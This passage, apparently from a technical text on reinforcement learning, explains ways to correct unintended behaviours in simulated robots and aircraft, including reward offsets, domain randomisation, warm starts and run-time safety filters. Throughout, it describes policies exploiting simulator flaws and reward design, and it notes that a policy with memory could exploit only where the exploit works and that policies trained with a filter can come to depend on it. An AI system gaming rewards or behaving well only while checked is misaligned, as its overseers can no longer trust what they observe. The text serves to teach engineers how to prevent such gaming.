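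Termination conditions can rule out a behaviour without changing the physics, as the height rule did for the humanoid that slid on its hips. Their effect depends on whether rewards are positive or negative. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ended an episode when a simulated pendulum tipped more than 1 radian from upright. The original reward was never positive, so they added 5 to it at every step.

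Suppose balancing earns −0.5 per step for 200 steps, while falling earns −1 per step for 5 steps. Without the added 5 per step, balancing totals −100 and falling totals −5, so falling earns the higher reward. With it, balancing totals 900 and falling totals 20. A termination condition can also prevent useful learning, because a robot that restarts whenever it falls cannot learn to get up.

*Domain randomisation* varies the simulator instead of repairing it. Each episode draws quantities such as friction, mass or delay at random, and the policy has to do well on average. Suppose an exploit earns 150 where the physics allows it and 10 elsewhere, while the intended behaviour earns 100 everywhere:

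| Share of simulators in which the exploit works | Exploit's average return | Intended behaviour's return |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150 | 100 |
| 50% | 80 | 100 |
| 20% | 38 | 100 |

The exploit stops being worthwhile when it works in fewer than about 64% of the simulators. Averaging over simulators does not correct a flaw in the reward, however. If a dive earns 88 and an orbit earns 60 in every version of the physics, the dive still earns more on average.

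The variation also has to affect whatever the exploit depends on. Changing the weight of the boxes would not stop agents from surfing, because the faulty movement rule would stay the same. A policy with memory might detect which simulator it is in and use the exploit only where it works. If the exploit worked in half the simulators, that policy would get an average reward of 125, more than the intended behaviour would.

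Yin and colleagues randomised their quadrotor's starting position, speed and dynamics, and widened the ranges as training went on. The policy then flew the real drone without further training. Their comparisons changed other parts of the method, so they do not show how much the randomisation contributed. Very wide randomisation can make a policy too cautious, because the same weights must work for every version of the machine.

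### Starting from a better policy

Sometimes the reward already favours the intended behaviour, but training rarely finds it. A *warm start* makes that behaviour more likely from the outset by first training the policy to imitate demonstrations. In the two-mode model, raising the starting probability of the intended mode from 0.1% to 10% shortens the wait by a factor of almost 80.

Coletti and colleagues tried this after their flying wing had failed to learn from scratch. They wrote a guidance law that turns towards the target unless the target is behind the aircraft and too close for it to turn onto. In that case, the aircraft flies straight on until it has room. They trained the network to match the law's commands for a short period, during which the critic also learned from the flights, and then continued with PPO. Each method produced ten policies:

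| Training | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| PPO only | 2% |
| Imitation only | 32% |
| Imitation, then PPO | 57% |

The 57% average combines five policies that succeeded about 95% of the time with four that succeeded only about 10% of the time. The failed policies tended to spiral around the target because they had not learned to fly past it before turning.

Discounting is unlikely to explain the spiral, because the discount factor was 0.99995 and a reward 10,000 steps away still had about 61% of its weight. The PPO-only policies failed differently, by spiralling away from their starting points. Coletti and colleagues suggest this outward spiral may be a local optimum, since some aircraft happened to hit the target as they fell.

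The best policy matched the guidance law's 100% success rate on the standard test, and some policies found shorter paths. On moving targets, which the policies had not been trained on, the law succeeded 61% of the time and the best policy 38%. An engineer with a guidance law this good may not need a learned policy for the same job. Warm starting is more useful when the policy must then learn to do something the law cannot.

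Starting training with a policy learned from demonstrations does not change which behaviour gets the most reward. If a dive still gets more reward than an orbit, further training can undo what the policy learned from the demonstrations.

A *motion prior* rewards movement that resembles recordings of people or animals, so the demonstrations keep influencing the robot throughout training. Jiang and colleagues go further and reward the humanoid for following particular recordings. In their tests, an attempt fails if the height of the robot's body differs from the recording by more than 20 centimetres, so sliding on the hips could not pass as walking. This limits the robot to recorded movements that its body can perform. Bora's impossible one-legged pose shows what can happen when a reference is wrong.

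Engineers can also make the start of training easier. Jiang and colleagues trained one version of the humanoid in weaker gravity at first, so that it stayed upright long enough to learn difficult balancing movements. Its average error in following these movements was 76 millimetres, compared with 81 for a version trained in normal gravity without smoothness penalties, but it did not succeed more often.

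Resetting some or all of a network's weights makes sense when the network itself is limiting learning, as in Nikishin and colleagues' experiments. If engineers correct the reward and recalculate the stored rewards, a new critic also has no outdated ratings to unlearn. Resetting only the last layers of the policy can make its actions more varied while keeping some of what the earlier layers learned.

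Restarting training from random weights removes the old behaviour, but the same reward and simulator may produce it again. Coletti and colleagues trained ten policies from random weights using only PPO, and the policies' average success rate was 2%.

### Blocking actions in flight

A run-time safety filter checks each command before the machine carries it out. Hamilton and colleagues describe one simple design, which switches to a backup controller when the policy's command would lead out of a safe set of states:

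$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{policy}} & \text{if the predicted state stays in the safe set} \\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Another design changes the command as little as possible. In both cases, the filter has to act while recovery is still possible. If an aircraft is sinking at 10 metres per second and can accelerate upwards at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop sinking. A filter that enforces a minimum height of 50 metres therefore has to act at 60 metres.

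A filter added after training does not change the policy's weights, so the policy keeps commanding a dive and the backup controller keeps pulling the aircraft out. The aircraft may repeat this cycle for the whole flight without completing an orbit. If the filter fails or someone turns it off, the aircraft will dive again.

Training with the filter switched on can make the policy depend on it. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. In the docking tasks, the filter enforced speed limits. These are the average success rates for PPO with one type of filter:

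| Docking task | Penalty when the filter steps in | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Without a penalty, a policy can issue an unsafe command and still receive the reward for the action as corrected by the safety filter, so training may reinforce the unsafe command. Policies did not always come to depend on the filter, and dependence varied between policies trained with the same settings. A penalty made dependence less likely. Overall, the most effective method was to train without a filter and penalise violations of the safety limits.

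The number of filter interventions is also a useful measure of how often the policy still attempts the unwanted behaviour, as long as training does not penalise the interventions.

### What engineers need to know in advance

The corrections differ in how much someone has to know about the unintended mode before using them:

| Correction | What engineers need to know |
|---|---|
| Restricting commands | Which commands the unwanted behaviour needs and the intended one can do without |
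| Penalising abrupt commands | That the unwanted behaviour involves rapid changes |
| Repairing the simulator | The exact fault |
| Varying the simulator | Which physical quantities are uncertain, and by how much |
| Demonstrations and motion priors | What the intended behaviour looks like |
| Resets and fresh training | Nothing about either behaviour |
| Run-time filter | Which states are unsafe, and how to recover before reaching them |

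Demonstrations, smoothness penalties and domain randomisation can work against a behaviour that nobody has seen yet. A safety filter can too, if the behaviour crosses a limit that engineers have already set. A filter with a minimum height would stop any descent towards the ground, whether a dive, a spiral or something new. It would not stop a humanoid from sliding on its hips unless engineers had also prohibited that posture.
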